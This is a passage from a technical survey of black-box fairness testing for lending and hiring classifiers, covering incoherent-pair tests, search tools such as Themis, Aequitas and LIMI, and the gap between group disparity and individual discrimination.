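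Many textbooks instead use an approximation, which divides the squared difference by the number of conflicts. Here it gives (15 − 5)²/20 = 5 and a p-value of 0.025, which overstates the evidence. With so few conflicts, the exact calculation is easy enough that the approximation is unnecessary.

The result is also fragile. If one conflict had gone the other way, the split would have been 14 to 6 and the p-value 0.12. Even if conflicts really do favour men three to one, a second test with 20 conflicts would have only about a 62% chance of finding 15 or more that favour men. A tester who checks several attributes has to be stricter. Four independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by four, to 0.0125, and the 15 to 5 split would not meet that threshold.

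The calculation doesn't use the 180 pairs that agree, so the p-value would be the same if the 20 conflicts had come from 20,000 pairs. But the approval rate for men's applications would then be only 0.05 percentage points higher than for women's, instead of 5 points higher. The tester should report this difference along with the p-value.

McNemar's test needs no baseline of identical inputs, because if the attribute has no effect, conflicts are equally likely in both directions, however noisy the service is and however unevenly the noise affects applicants. But the test cannot detect discrimination that balances out. A lender that favours men for small loans and women for large ones might produce ten conflicts each way, and the p-value would be 1. If the classifier always gave the same answer to the same input, each of those 20 conflicts would prove that it depends on sex. With a noisy service,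 only a comparison with identical inputs could reveal that there were more conflicts than noise alone would produce.

The coin-toss calculation also requires independent pairs, so 20 variants of each of ten people's applications do not count as 200 independent pairs. The order in which the two versions are submitted can also bias the result. If the man's version always goes first and the service is stricter with the second of two similar applications, the service will seem to favour men. Choosing the order at random for each pair prevents this.

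### Rate limits and pooled queries

Researchers who train their own network can query it as often as they like. Scenario B alone took 12,300 queries per network, including the 50 original profiles. A remote service may allow far fewer, and Le Merrer and Trédan point out that an ordinary query limit can get a user blocked or banned for trying to test the service. These limits also have a legitimate use, because they hinder people who attack online models by querying them.

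If a service accepts ten applications a day from each user, testing the 107 pairs for all four features would take 22 days, and testing the 1,704 pairs for sex/status would take 341. At the rate of 2.2 changes a year that Chauvin and colleagues counted at Fireworks, there is an 87% chance that the model will change at least once in those 341 days, so the results would probably describe more than one model. The 5,000 queries for the noisy service would take over 500 days. These figures assume random pairs, and Le Merrer and Trédan left open whether a better search would need fewer.

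Users can get around a limit per person by dividing the pairs among themselves. If 107 people each send one pair, the test is over in a day. Each person should send both halves of a pair, because hidden inputs may differ between accounts. Researchers have used many accounts in this way before. Chen and colleagues ran 43 Uber accounts that acted as clients to study how surge pricing affected passengers and drivers.

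Pooling is much less efficient if people only compare the decisions they happen to have received. Le Merrer and Trédan liken this to collecting a full set of coupons when each purchase contains a random one. The last few coupons take a long time to turn up, so covering a space of N possible inputs takes on the order of N × ln N random ones. With 24 yes-or-no features, that is about 279 million users' inputs, compared with 16.8 million if a tester can choose each one.

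To find an incoherent pair, users don't need to cover the whole space, but they do need two people who differ only in the protected feature. Suppose that one of the 24 features is protected and that all combinations are equally common. Among m users, the expected number of such pairs is about m²/33.6 million, so a group of 5,800 can expect one. Collecting 107 pairs would take about 60,000 people, whereas 107 coordinated users could test as many with two queries each. Real people resemble one another more than this calculation assumes, which makes matches more common, but exact ages and loan amounts make them much rarer.

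Users also lose privacy when they share real decisions. In the German Credit example, as Le Merrer and Trédan note, they would have to disclose their savings and employment status to each other. They would also have to reveal the protected attribute, which may be their origin or religion. Removing names offers limited protection, because a record detailed enough to show that two people match on every legitimate feature may also identify them. Coordinated testers can avoid these disclosures by sending invented profiles, if the service accepts them.

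## Can a tester find such pairs faster than by random trial?

A tester who draws every pair at random can't use the result of one draw to improve the next. Since 2017, software engineers have built "fairness testing" tools that search for incoherent pairs more cleverly. Most of these tools are much better than random trial at finding more pairs once they have one, but they help less with finding the first, which may be the only pair a user needs.

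### Random inputs with a stopping rule

The earliest of these tools, Themis, still draws its inputs at random. Galhotra and colleagues designed it to measure the causal discrimination score, the share of inputs whose label would flip after some change to the protected attributes. Themis repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random input and record its label.
2. Keep the legitimate features fixed and try the other values of the protected attribute until the label changes or no values are left.
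3. If the label changed, count the input.
4. After a minimum number of inputs, stop if z√(p(1 − p)/r) is smaller than the chosen margin of error.

Here r is the number of inputs drawn so far, p is the share of them that Themis has counted, and z depends on the confidence the tester wants (2.58 for 99%). For a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, she needs 664 inputs in the worst case, when p is 50%. If p is 4.25%, the rate for all four protected features in the German Credit experiment, she needs only about 108. But a 5-point margin is larger than that estimate, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 2,700 inputs.

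The formula fails when Themis has found no conflict, because p is then zero and so is the calculated error, however few inputs the tester has tried. Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum number of inputs and reports a score of zero with no uncertainty. If that minimum were 100, the true score could still be as high as 4.5% at 99% confidence. Galhotra and colleagues nevertheless write that Themis can "verify" that many of the systems they tested do not discriminate by race or sex, and they give several of these systems a score below 0.01%. To show with 99% confidence that a score is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 46,000 random inputs with no conflicts.

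Themis reduces the number of queries in two ways. It stores every label it receives (caching), so a tester who checks sex, then age, then both together never sends the same input twice. It also uses pruning when the tester wants to find every set of attributes that scores above some threshold. With 20 attributes, there are more than a million possible sets. But if changing sex alone flips the label for 80% of inputs, allowing both sex and age to change must flip it for at least 80%, since age can stay the same. Themis therefore starts with single attributes and skips any larger set that contains one already over the threshold.

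With a threshold of 75%, pruning reduced the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average. Most of that average comes from a few systems. The reductions ranged from a factor of 1.2 to 735, and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values, was 26.4. Pruning reduces testing most on software that discriminates heavily, because Themis then finds small sets over the threshold early. It doesn't help a tester who only wants to know whether a lender uses sex, because she has no larger sets to skip.

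### Searching near a known pair

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) is based on the observation that small changes to an input rarely change a classifier's label. Suppose a man who works 40 hours a week gets one label and an otherwise identical woman gets the other. If both worked 41 hours, they would probably still get different labels. Incoherent pairs should therefore lie close together, so a tester who has found one should look for others nearby.

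The tool Aequitas searches in two phases. The global phase draws random inputs and tries every value of the protected attribute, much as Themis does. The local phase starts from an input that produced a conflict, raises or lowers one legitimate feature by one unit, and tests the protected attribute again. It then takes another step from the modified input.

The simplest version of Aequitas chooses the feature and the direction at random. A second version learns which direction to take for each feature, and a third also learns which features to change. Learning was slow in the experiments. Each success changed the probability of a direction by 0.001, so 100 successes in a row would have raised it only from 50% to 60%.

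Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six classifiers that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. They measured how long each method took to generate 10,000 inputs that belong to a conflicting pair. On average, the third version of Aequitas took 83% less time than random search. For a neural network, the time fell from 6,157 seconds to 208.

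This gain begins only after the search finds a first pair. For one of the six classifiers, a support vector machine, the label depended on sex for an estimated 0.33% of inputs. Random search and the global phase of Aequitas would each need about 300 inputs on average to find one. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) warns that both Themis and Aequitas can miss many combinations of legitimate features where discrimination may exist.

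### Borrowing the path through a program

*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2019) adapted symbolic execution, a method for testing ordinary software. The testing tool runs a program and records the conditions that the input met, such as "savings above 500" and "age below 30". It then reverses one condition and uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of constraints, to find an input that meets the new list. Each test therefore follows a different path through the program.

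A tester with black-box access cannot see these paths, so Agarwal and colleagues approximated them with LIME, a tool that queries a classifier on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. They used it to build a small decision tree around each input, with a confidence value for every condition. Until their method finds a pair, it reverses high-confidence conditions, which should lead to a region where the classifier behaves differently. After that, it reverses low-confidence conditions and keeps the rest, so the classifier probably treats the new input the same way as the old one. They call this second step directed search.

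They compared the new method with Themis on 12 combinations of a dataset and a protected attribute, with up to 1,000 test cases for each. They first corrected Themis, which was producing duplicate tests. On average, 30.3% of the new method's test cases revealed discrimination, against 6.4% for Themis. For sex in a census dataset, the new method found discrimination in 462 of 1,000 cases and Themis in 1 of 990. On a fraud-detection dataset, Themis found three cases of discrimination and the new method found none.

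Agarwal and colleagues switched off directed search for four of the combinations to measure how much it contributed. The average success rate fell from 43.9% to 25.2%. This average understates the effect because the rate for one dataset, on car rentals, stayed near 80% either way. For the other three combinations, the average rate fell from 31.8% to 7.5%.

Real data helped most in finding a first pair. With both kinds of search switched off, about 25% of records tested from the training data revealed discrimination, compared with 12% of random inputs. An outside tester seldom has the training data but may be able to collect similar profiles.

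These success rates also leave out many of the queries a tester must make. Agarwal and colleagues count test cases, but each one requires further queries to vary the protected attribute and build the local tree. LIME uses 5,000 altered copies per explanation by default, so 1,000 test cases could take around five million queries. Its standard software is also designed for classifiers that return probabilities, which many services do not provide.

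### More realistic inputs

A search that changes features freely can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 10-year-old applying for a loan, an example from *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Their tool, LIMI, tries to generate more natural profiles with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other on real data. One network, the generator, turns lists of random numbers into artificial records, and the other learns to distinguish these from real ones. After training, the generator produces records that resemble the population.

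LIMI looks for pairs near the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes. An applicant with excellent finances will probably get a loan regardless of sex, but a slight preference for men can decide a borderline case. LIMI first uses a generator to turn lists of random numbers into a million artificial records, then runs the classifier on each record to get a label and a confidence score. It uses the confident results to fit a flat boundary between the labels in the space of those lists. It then moves each list onto this boundary in a single step, adds one candidate on either side in case the estimate is slightly off, and turns all of these lists into records. Finally, it changes the protected attribute in these records and checks whether the label flips.

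In one hour of testing a neural network trained on the census data, LIMI found 86,065 inputs whose label depended on sex. Aequitas found 3,484 and symbolic generation found 1,806. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair, which use the network's internals, each found between 11,540 and 12,791. ADF and EIDIG use gradients (how strongly each input feature affects the output), and NeuronFair examines individual neurons. In this test, a good model of the population was therefore more useful than access to the internals.

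LIMI needs a sample of that population, and its published version needs confidence scores as well as labels. It also needs far more queries than an ordinary user could make. At ten queries a day, the million used to estimate the boundary would take 274 years.

Xiao and colleagues measure naturalness by comparing the values in each column, and the relationships between pairs of columns, with those in the original data. LIMI scored above 80% in every setting. A good score does not guarantee that every record makes sense, and changing the protected attribute can make a realistic record unrealistic. If a tester changes only the sex in a married man's census record, the relationship field will still be "husband" for a woman.

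*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing "husband" to "wife" at the same time. This makes the two profiles more plausible, but they no longer differ only in sex. They can therefore form an incoherent pair only if the tester also counts the relationship field as protected.

Their tool, Remi, also learns rules that describe where conflicts occur. In one example, a hiring program compares applicants' years of experience with the rank of their college, and changing an applicant's ethnicity can shift that rank by five. Among 30,000 generated applicants, 2,250 would have received a different decision after such a change. Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these cases. The program's code shows a simpler pattern, in which most of the conflicts arise when experience minus the more favourable rank lies between −5 and 0. Remi probably needed so many rules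 because each rule limits features separately and cannot express a difference between two of them. Still, a tester could use such rules to decide where to look next, and Remi can learn them from the program's decisions alone.

### Causal guidance and clusters of outcomes

Features that depend on the protected attribute can also guide the search. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, observed that some legitimate features interact much more strongly with a protected attribute than others. In census data, for example, age interacts more with marital status than with education. Their method, CausalFT, estimates from the training data which legitimate feature the protected attribute influences most. It then has an existing search tool treat that feature as protected too, so the two members of a pair may differ in both age and marital status. CausalFT keeps these two features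 fixed while the tool varies the others.

This loosens the definition, so CausalFT has to repair the results. If two inputs differ in marital status as well as age, it searches the test data for a new partner that differs only in age and gets a different label. If it finds none, it counts the input as a failure. Du and Chen report that CausalFT improved the underlying tool in 1,209 of 1,296 cases (93%). These cases combine 18 dataset-attribute pairs with four models, six search tools and three measures of fairness. Each run is counted once per measure, so there were 432 different set-ups. Three of the six search tools work without access to the model's internals, but CausalFT always needs training data.

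In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) look for inputs where the protected attributes matter most. Their tool, HyFair, takes one set of legitimate features, tries all combinations of the protected attributes, and counts the distinct scores the classifier gives, treating scores as distinct if they are more than 5 percentage points apart. In one census network, HyFair found 2,245 inputs with at least two distinct scores, but on average only 3.8 of them reached the maximum of 19.

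A tester who sees only "grant" or "refuse" can observe at most two outcomes. HyFair would also count scores of 10% and 20% as different even if both led to a refusal, so a cluster of scores need not contain an incoherent pair. The count is more useful to a developer, who can start with the cases where the classifier is most erratic.

### Exact analysis of the model

A tester with access to the model itself can sometimes prove that no such pair exists without trying every input. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, join two copies of a neural network into one. Both copies receive the same legitimate features, but each has its own protected attributes, and the combined network outputs 1 if their labels differ. Their tool, PyFair, then uses a solver to search for an input that produces a 1. If it covers every path through the combined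 network and finds no such input, the original network has no incoherent pair.

The proof holds only if the solver receives an exact description of the network and of the permitted inputs. The number of paths can also be enormous. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off, so two copies of a network with 23 units have 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, on-off patterns, although many of these can never occur. If PyFair runs out of time, Huang and colleagues report the result as inconclusive.

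HyFair also uses a solver, and its results show why such proofs need checking. Akash and colleagues treat two of their 20 networks as certified free of discrimination, but they also report that an older tool, Fairify, found conflicting pairs in both. The two tools may have represented the networks or the definition of fairness differently. A tester who can run the original network can check Fairify's pairs by entering them and comparing the outputs.

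A program can also exactly analyze ensembles of decision trees, which combine the answers of many trees. Each tree divides the input space into finitely many boxes and gives one answer within each, so the program can search for combinations of boxes that produce a conflict. But it needs the thresholds that define the boxes, which a tester cannot read directly from the labels alone.

| Method | How it chooses inputs | What it needs besides labels |
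|---|---|---|
| Themis | At random | Nothing |
| Aequitas | Small steps from a known conflict | Nothing |
| Symbolic generation | Reverses conditions in a fitted tree | Usually scores; training data helps |
| LIMI | Near an estimated decision boundary | Scores and population data |
| CausalFT | Guides another search tool | Training data, plus whatever that tool needs |
| ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair | Gradients or neuron activity | The model's internals |
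| HyFair, PyFair | A solver | The model's internals |

### A high hit rate does not mean widespread discrimination

Guided search succeeds by concentrating its queries where conflicts are common, so its hit rate, the share of its inputs that reveal a conflict, is a poor guide to how common conflicts are elsewhere. Udeshi and colleagues measured the hit rate and also estimated the share of discriminatory inputs in the whole input space by sampling it uniformly.

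| Classifier | Hit rate of guided search | Estimated share of all inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed for fairness | 70.3% | 3.86% | 18 |
| Ensemble | 37.9% | 7.73% | 4.9 |
| Random forest | 35.0% | 8.84% | 4.0 |
| Decision tree | 6.7% | 0.48% | 14 |
| Neural network | 2.9% | 0.39% | 7.4 |
| Standard support vector machine | 1.2% | 0.33% | 3.7 |

The hit rates even rank the classifiers wrongly. The classifier designed for fairness looks twice as bad as the random forest, but its label depends on sex for less than half as many inputs. A tester also can't correct the hit rate with a fixed factor, because the ratio between the two columns varies from 3.7 to 18.

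The hit rates may also include repeats. For the classifier designed for fairness, 70.3% of 357,375 generated inputs is about 251,000. But Udeshi and colleagues put the input space at one million inputs, and 3.86% of that is 38,600. Either Aequitas counted many inputs more than once or the input space is much larger than they say.

In the invented nightclub, a search's hit rate can be far higher than the share of real visitors affected. The nightclub's policy considers age only for visitors in disguise. Once a search has found one disguised visitor whose age matters, it can find another conflict by changing his socks, but not by removing his disguise. It therefore learns to keep the disguise, and its hit rate approaches 100%. But if one real visitor in a hundred wears a disguise, age affects the decision for at most 1% of real visitors.

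Uniform sampling solves only part of this problem, because real applicants are not spread evenly over the input space. Unrealistic inputs can push an estimate of discrimination in either direction. Random values of the protected features seem to have exaggerated discrimination in the German Credit experiment, but in the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, real records revealed conflicts about twice as often as random ones.

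LIMI's natural-looking inputs can't be used to estimate the rate either, because the tool is designed to move them towards the decision boundary. To measure the rate, Xiao and colleagues instead test the records in the original dataset and count how many change label when the protected attribute changes. An outside tester can do the same with a random sample of realistic applicants. She should draw this sample independently of any guided search and leave the pairs from that search out of the calculation.

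## Can a classifier disadvantage a group without producing any incoherent pair?

A classifier can disadvantage a group without producing any incoherent pair. Suppose a lender considers only income and grants a loan to every applicant who earns at least €30,000 a year. In one group 60% of applicants earn that much, and in another only 30% do. If a tester changes an applicant's group and leaves the income alone, the decision never changes, so the lender has no incoherent pairs. But applicants in the first group get loans twice as often as those in the second.

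This is a group disparity, a difference between groups in the share of people who get the favourable label. One way to measure it is to subtract the lower rate from the higher, which gives 30 percentage points here. Another is to divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.5. Le Merrer and Trédan use the ratio, with a threshold of 0.8 that goes back to the "80 percent rule", or four-fifths rule, of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The income lender falls well below it. (Whether its policy is unlawful is a separate question.)

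The ratio and the difference between two groups' rates can each mislead when used alone. A lender that accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another has a ratio of 0.82 and passes the four-fifths rule, yet it refuses the second group ten times as often. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a difference of only one percentage point but a ratio of 0.5. A tester should therefore report the rates for both groups.

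The difference in income may itself result from discrimination elsewhere. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of police whose racially discriminatory arrests leave some job applicants with criminal records that equally qualified applicants of another race don't have. An employer with a race-neutral rule then treats the two unequally. The 2025 version proposes an "iterated audit" to measure such indirect effects, and one of its field experiments shows how racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring. An incoherent-pair test of the last decision holds the criminal record fixed, so it cannot detect what earlier decisions contributed.

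### A postcode instead of origin

Now suppose a lender ignores income and decides by postcode. Its 400 applicants come equally from four postcodes, and half of them belong to each of two groups:

| Postcode | Group one | Group two | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | grant |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | grant |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | refuse |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | refuse |

The lender accepts 150 of the 200 applicants in group one (75%) and 50 of the 200 in group two (25%). There are again no incoherent pairs, because two applicants from the same postcode always get the same answer. The postcode is a proxy, a feature that looks legitimate but is correlated with a protected attribute.

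Galhotra and colleagues describe software that Amazon used in 2016 to choose which parts of the United States would get free same-day delivery. The software did not consider race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often while including every neighbourhood around them. After protests from politicians and residents, Amazon reversed its decision within days.

Changing only the protected attribute in a classifier's input doesn't change the attribute's proxies, as Chockler and Halpern (2022) explain in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*. Suppose a bank's system reads from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. A person's religion affects which holidays she celebrates. But if a tester changes only the religion on the application form, the posts stay the same, and so does the input that the system uses.

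### Equal rates with many incoherent pairs

A classifier can also produce incoherent pairs without any group disparity. Suppose a lender grants small loans only to men and large loans only to women, and half of each sex asks for a small loan. Both sexes have an approval rate of 50%, but every pair that differs only in sex is incoherent.

Galhotra and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a lender approves a random 30% of applicants of one race and the 30% of applicants of the other race who have the most savings. The approval rates are equal. Suppose that savings have the same distribution in both groups, and that the lender fixes the random outcome once for each application. Two applicants who differ only in race then get different decisions if the random draw approves one and the savings rule rejects the other, or if the draw rejects one and the savings rule approves the other.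 This happens in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs.

A lender can create incoherent pairs by removing a group disparity. The income lender could raise its threshold for the first group and lower it for the second until 45% of each group pass. Applicants with incomes between the two thresholds would then get a loan only as members of the second group. Such applicants make up at least 15% of the first group, because 60% earn over €30,000 and only 45% pass the higher threshold. They also make up at least 15% of the second group, because the lower threshold admits 45% instead of 30%. At least 15% of pairs are therefore incoherent, although the two approval rates are equal.

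### From the disparity ratio to the pair rate

Le Merrer and Trédan derived a formula that connects the two measures. They take one set of legitimate features and create two applicants from it, one in the disadvantaged group and one in the advantaged group. Call them twins. Let A be the event that the classifier accepts the disadvantaged twin, and B the event that it accepts the advantaged one. The twins form an incoherent pair if it accepts exactly one of them:

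P(pair) = P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) = P(A) + P(B) − 2P(A and B).

Now let α be the disparity ratio, P(A)/P(B). Then P(A) = α·P(B), and the chance that the classifier accepts both twins is P(A)·P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the chance that it accepts the advantaged twin if it accepts the other. Substituting these gives

P(pair) = P(B)(1 + α − 2α·P(B|A)).

Suppose the classifier accepts half of the advantaged twins and α is 0.8, exactly on the four-fifths threshold. It then accepts 40% of the disadvantaged twins. The share of incoherent pairs still depends on how the two decisions are related:

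| Relation between the two decisions | P(B given A) | Incoherent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts the disadvantaged twin only if it accepts the other | 1 | 10% |
| The decisions are independent | 0.5 | 50% |
| It never accepts both | 0 | 90% |

Le Merrer and Trédan discuss the first two cases and consider independence unrealistic. In the first case, the formula simplifies to P(B)(1 − α), the difference between the two acceptance rates. This supports their conclusion that a larger disparity makes incoherent pairs easier to find. The conclusion doesn't hold in general, because if the decisions are independent and P(B) is 0.5, half of all pairs are incoherent whatever the value of α.

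Low acceptance rates also make incoherent pairs harder to find. An employer that accepts 2% of advantaged twins and 1% of disadvantaged ones has a ratio of 0.5, much worse than 0.8. But if it never prefers a disadvantaged twin, only 1% of pairs are incoherent, so a tester would need 100 random pairs on average to find one, compared with 10 in the first case in the table.

The formula compares acceptance rates between twins, which are profiles that differ only in the protected attribute, whereas the four-fifths rule compares them between real groups of applicants. Le Merrer and Trédan define α as the ratio of acceptance rates for the two values of the protected attribute, without distinguishing between these comparisons. The two ratios are equal if both groups have the same mix of legitimate features, but real groups seldom do. For the income lender, the ratio is 0.5 among real applicants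 and 1 among twins. Someone who put 0.5 into the formula, and assumed that the lender never favors the twin from the disadvantaged group, would expect 30% of pairs to be incoherent, when in fact none are.

### Twenty systems, two scores

Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to measure group and causal discrimination in 20 systems trained on US census data or German Credit data. The group score is the highest rate of favourable labels in any group minus the lowest. The causal score is the share of inputs whose label would flip under some change to the protected attribute. Twelve of the systems use four methods from research on avoiding discrimination, A to D, and are designed to be fair with respect to either sex or race. The other eight use four standard methods, E to H, and are not designed to be fair.

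Eleven systems had a causal score above 1% for at least one attribute. All figures are percentages. German Credit does not include race, and its "sex" values come from the unreliable sex/status code.

| System | Data | Made fair for | Race, group | Race, causal | Sex, group | Sex, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (logistic regression) | Credit | sex | – | – | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| A | Census | sex | 2.10 | 2.25 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
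| A | Census | race | 2.10 | 1.13 | 8.90 | 7.20 |
| B (decision tree) | Credit | sex | – | – | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| B | Census | sex | 36.55 | 38.40 | 0.52 | 11.27 |
| B | Census | race | 2.28 | 1.78 | 5.84 | 5.80 |
| C (naive Bayes) | Census | sex | 2.43 | 2.91 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| C | Census | race | 0.08 | 0.08 | 35.20 | 34.50 |
| D (decision tree, altered data) | Census | race | 0.12 | 0.13 | 4.64 | 4.94 |
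| G (standard logistic regression) | Credit | nothing | – | – | 3.94 | 2.41 |
| G | Census | nothing | 0.02 | 2.80 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

Decision tree B, which was trained on census data to be fair with respect to sex, shows the greatest contrast. Its group score for sex was only 0.52%, but its causal score was 11.27%. The conflicts in both directions add up to 11.27% of inputs and differ by 0.52 points, so the tree favoured one sex for about 5.9% of inputs and the other for about 5.4%, and these effects mostly cancelled out. Its training method aims for equal group rates, which it nearly achieved.

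The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race, which it had not been trained to ignore. System C shows a similar pattern. When it was made fair for race, its scores for race were 0.08%, but both its scores for sex were around 35%. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that avoiding discrimination by one attribute may create discrimination by another. The table is consistent with this, but it includes no version of B or C trained without a fairness requirement for comparison.

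They also report that changing sex, marital status or race, alone or together, would flip tree B's label for 77.2% of inputs. They take this as a sign that software can achieve fairness overall by discriminating severely within smaller groups. But letting a tester change more attributes can never lower the causal score. Changing only marital status gave a score of 36.1%, and changing only race gave 36.6%, so the 77.2% does not show that the tree treats the sexes more unequally within any group.

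### A theorem and seven exceptions

Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group score never exceeds the causal score. If the attribute has two values, every possible input can be matched with its twin, so each group contains one member of every pair. Pairs whose members get the same decision add equally to both groups' totals. Only incoherent pairs can make the totals differ, and each one changes the difference by one. The difference between the two groups' rates therefore cannot be larger than the share of incoherent pairs. If the attribute has more than two values, the same argument applies to the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

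However, their results break this order seven times. Six of the exceptions are in the table above: both scores for system A made fair for race, both for B made fair for race, the sex scores for C made fair for race, and the sex scores for G on the credit data. The seventh is system F on the census data, which has a group score of 0.11% for race and a causal score of 0.05%.

Since the theorem is correct for the full set of inputs, the exceptions must come from Themis's use of random samples. Galhotra and colleagues give a margin of error of 5 points at 99% confidence for their search experiments, but none for these scores. If they used the same margin here, sampling error would easily explain all seven exceptions, the largest of which is 1.7 points. If half of all inputs get the favourable label, a 1.7-point gap would need about 7,500 inputs per group to be statistically significant at the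 5% level.

Sampling error also tends to inflate the group score. Themis subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, so the score is never negative, and two groups with the same true rate will usually appear to differ slightly.

With a 5-point margin, most of the scores in the table would be indistinguishable from zero, but tree B's group and causal scores would still be distinguishable from each other. The group score is the difference between two estimated rates, so its margin could be about 7 points. The margin for the difference between the two scores would then be at most about 8.7 points, which is less than the observed difference of 10.75.

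The theorem can fail for real populations even without sampling error. Themis draws inputs evenly from all possible combinations, so every group has the same mix of incomes, jobs and other features. In a real population the groups differ, and the income lender can have a causal score of zero and a group disparity of 30 points. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this with an example of a lender that ignores age but gives more loans to older people because they tend to have higher incomes and savings. They call discrimination measured on such a limited set of inputs "apparent discrimination", although the bank's actual customers do experience it.

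*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of men and 11% of women in the census data earn more than $50,000. A classifier that predicted everyone's income correctly would therefore give women the favourable label at 0.36 times the rate for men. The four standard methods had group scores for sex of at most 0.26% on evenly drawn inputs, but we can infer little from those scores about how often the methods would give real men and women the favourable label. In German Credit, 73% of borrowers over 25 are good risks, compared with 58% of younger ones. A perfect classifier would therefore give younger borrowers the favourable label at 0.79 times the rate for older ones, narrowly failing the four-fifths rule on age.

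### Tests for proxies

A test for proxies measures how much the legitimate features reveal about the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the attribute from all the other features and measure its success by the AUC, the chance that it scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the other features identify the group perfectly. The AUC is 0.825 in the postcode example, and Ceccon and colleagues measured 0.93 for sex in the census data.

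This test examines all features together and does not identify the ones responsible. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) examines one feature at a time and looks for any value or range in which a group is heavily concentrated. An average measure such as correlation can miss such a concentration. In one experiment with artificial data, a group made up 20% of all people but 91% of those in one range, and the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02.

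Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, adjusts the threshold to the size of the group. In Sharma's experiments with artificial data, the test flags a value if the odds of belonging to the group are at least 19 times as high among people who have that value as among all applicants. If a group makes up 20% of applicants, the odds must rise from 1 to 4 to at least 19 to 4, which means that at least 83% of the people with the value belong to the group. For a group of 3%, the threshold is 37%. A fixed threshold of 95% would make proxies for small groups much harder to find, since a value would have to multiply the odds for the 3% group by about 614.

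In the census data, Sharma's test identifies "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also identifies China, India and Vietnam as countries of origin that are proxies for "Asian-Pacific Islander". Mutual information, which measures how much one feature reveals about another on average, ranks "United States" above all three. Few people in the data come from Vietnam, so that value has little effect on the average, however much it reveals about them.

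The factor of 19 is only an illustration, and Sharma leaves the choice to the organisation that runs the test. A factor of 19 would miss the proxy in the postcode example. Each group makes up half of the applicants there, so the threshold is 95%, but no postcode has more than 90% of either group. The lender still accepts 75% of one group and 25% of the other. Sharma's test also misses features that reveal a group only in combination.

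Chockler and Halpern give an example of such a combination. Suppose men and women are equally likely to own a pet, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men. Pet ownership alone reveals nothing about sex, but pet ownership and salary together reveal something. They propose that a regulator decide which inputs, such as salary, a bank may use despite their correlation with a protected attribute. The bank would have to show a business need for each. The regulator would then check whether adding the other inputs reveals more about the attribute than the allowed inputs do by themselves.

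For example, suppose that half of the applicants with a certain salary are women, but 80% of those who also shop at a certain store are. Shopping there raises the probability that an applicant is a woman by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8. Chockler and Halpern divide this increase by the standard deviation of the attribute, 0.5 for an even split, and get 0.6. If that is above the regulator's threshold, the store counts as a forbidden proxy. In principle, the regulator would have to check every combination of inputs, and 24 inputs have 16.8 million subsets. She can check only combinations that enough applicants share, which limits the work but leaves rare combinations untested.

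### What data a tester needs

All these tests need records of individual people that include the protected attribute or an estimate of it. Chockler and Halpern's regulator would also need a complete list of the system's inputs and where each comes from. They call such a system a "grey box" because the provider can keep the rest secret. A tester with only black-box access has none of this information.

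Lenders seldom know their applicants' race, and according to Sharma, they often estimate it from surname and address. These estimates pull the measured concentrations towards the average, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate.

Replacing each person's true group with the most likely one can hide a disparity completely. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a decision can be independent of the estimated group without being independent of the true one. In the four-postcode example, an analyst who knows only where people live would assign everyone in postcodes 1 and 2 to group one and everyone in 3 and 4 to group two. If the lender now accepts everyone in postcodes 1 and 3, the approval rate is 50% in both estimated groups. But the lender has accepted 130 of the 200 people who belong to group one (65%) and 70 of the 200 who belong to group two (35%).

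A tester who suspects a particular proxy, such as postcode, can still use pairs. She treats postcode as the protected attribute, changes only that, and checks whether the label changes. If it does, this proves that the classifier depends on postcode. To find out whether this disadvantages a group, she also needs to know which groups live in which postcodes, which she may be able to learn from public statistics.

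She can also measure the group disparity directly by sending realistic profiles from each group and comparing the approval rates. If the true rates are 60% and 30%, about 40 profiles per group give her an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For rates of 50% and 40%, she needs about 390. Realistic profiles are hard to get because they have to represent the people who actually apply. If she gives both groups the same incomes, as Themis does, her results leave out the disparity caused by income.

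### Removing the protected attribute

A provider can eliminate incoherent pairs by removing the protected attribute from the inputs, since the label can then depend only on the legitimate features. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness". The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls it generally insufficient, because features such as location can still encode the attribute.

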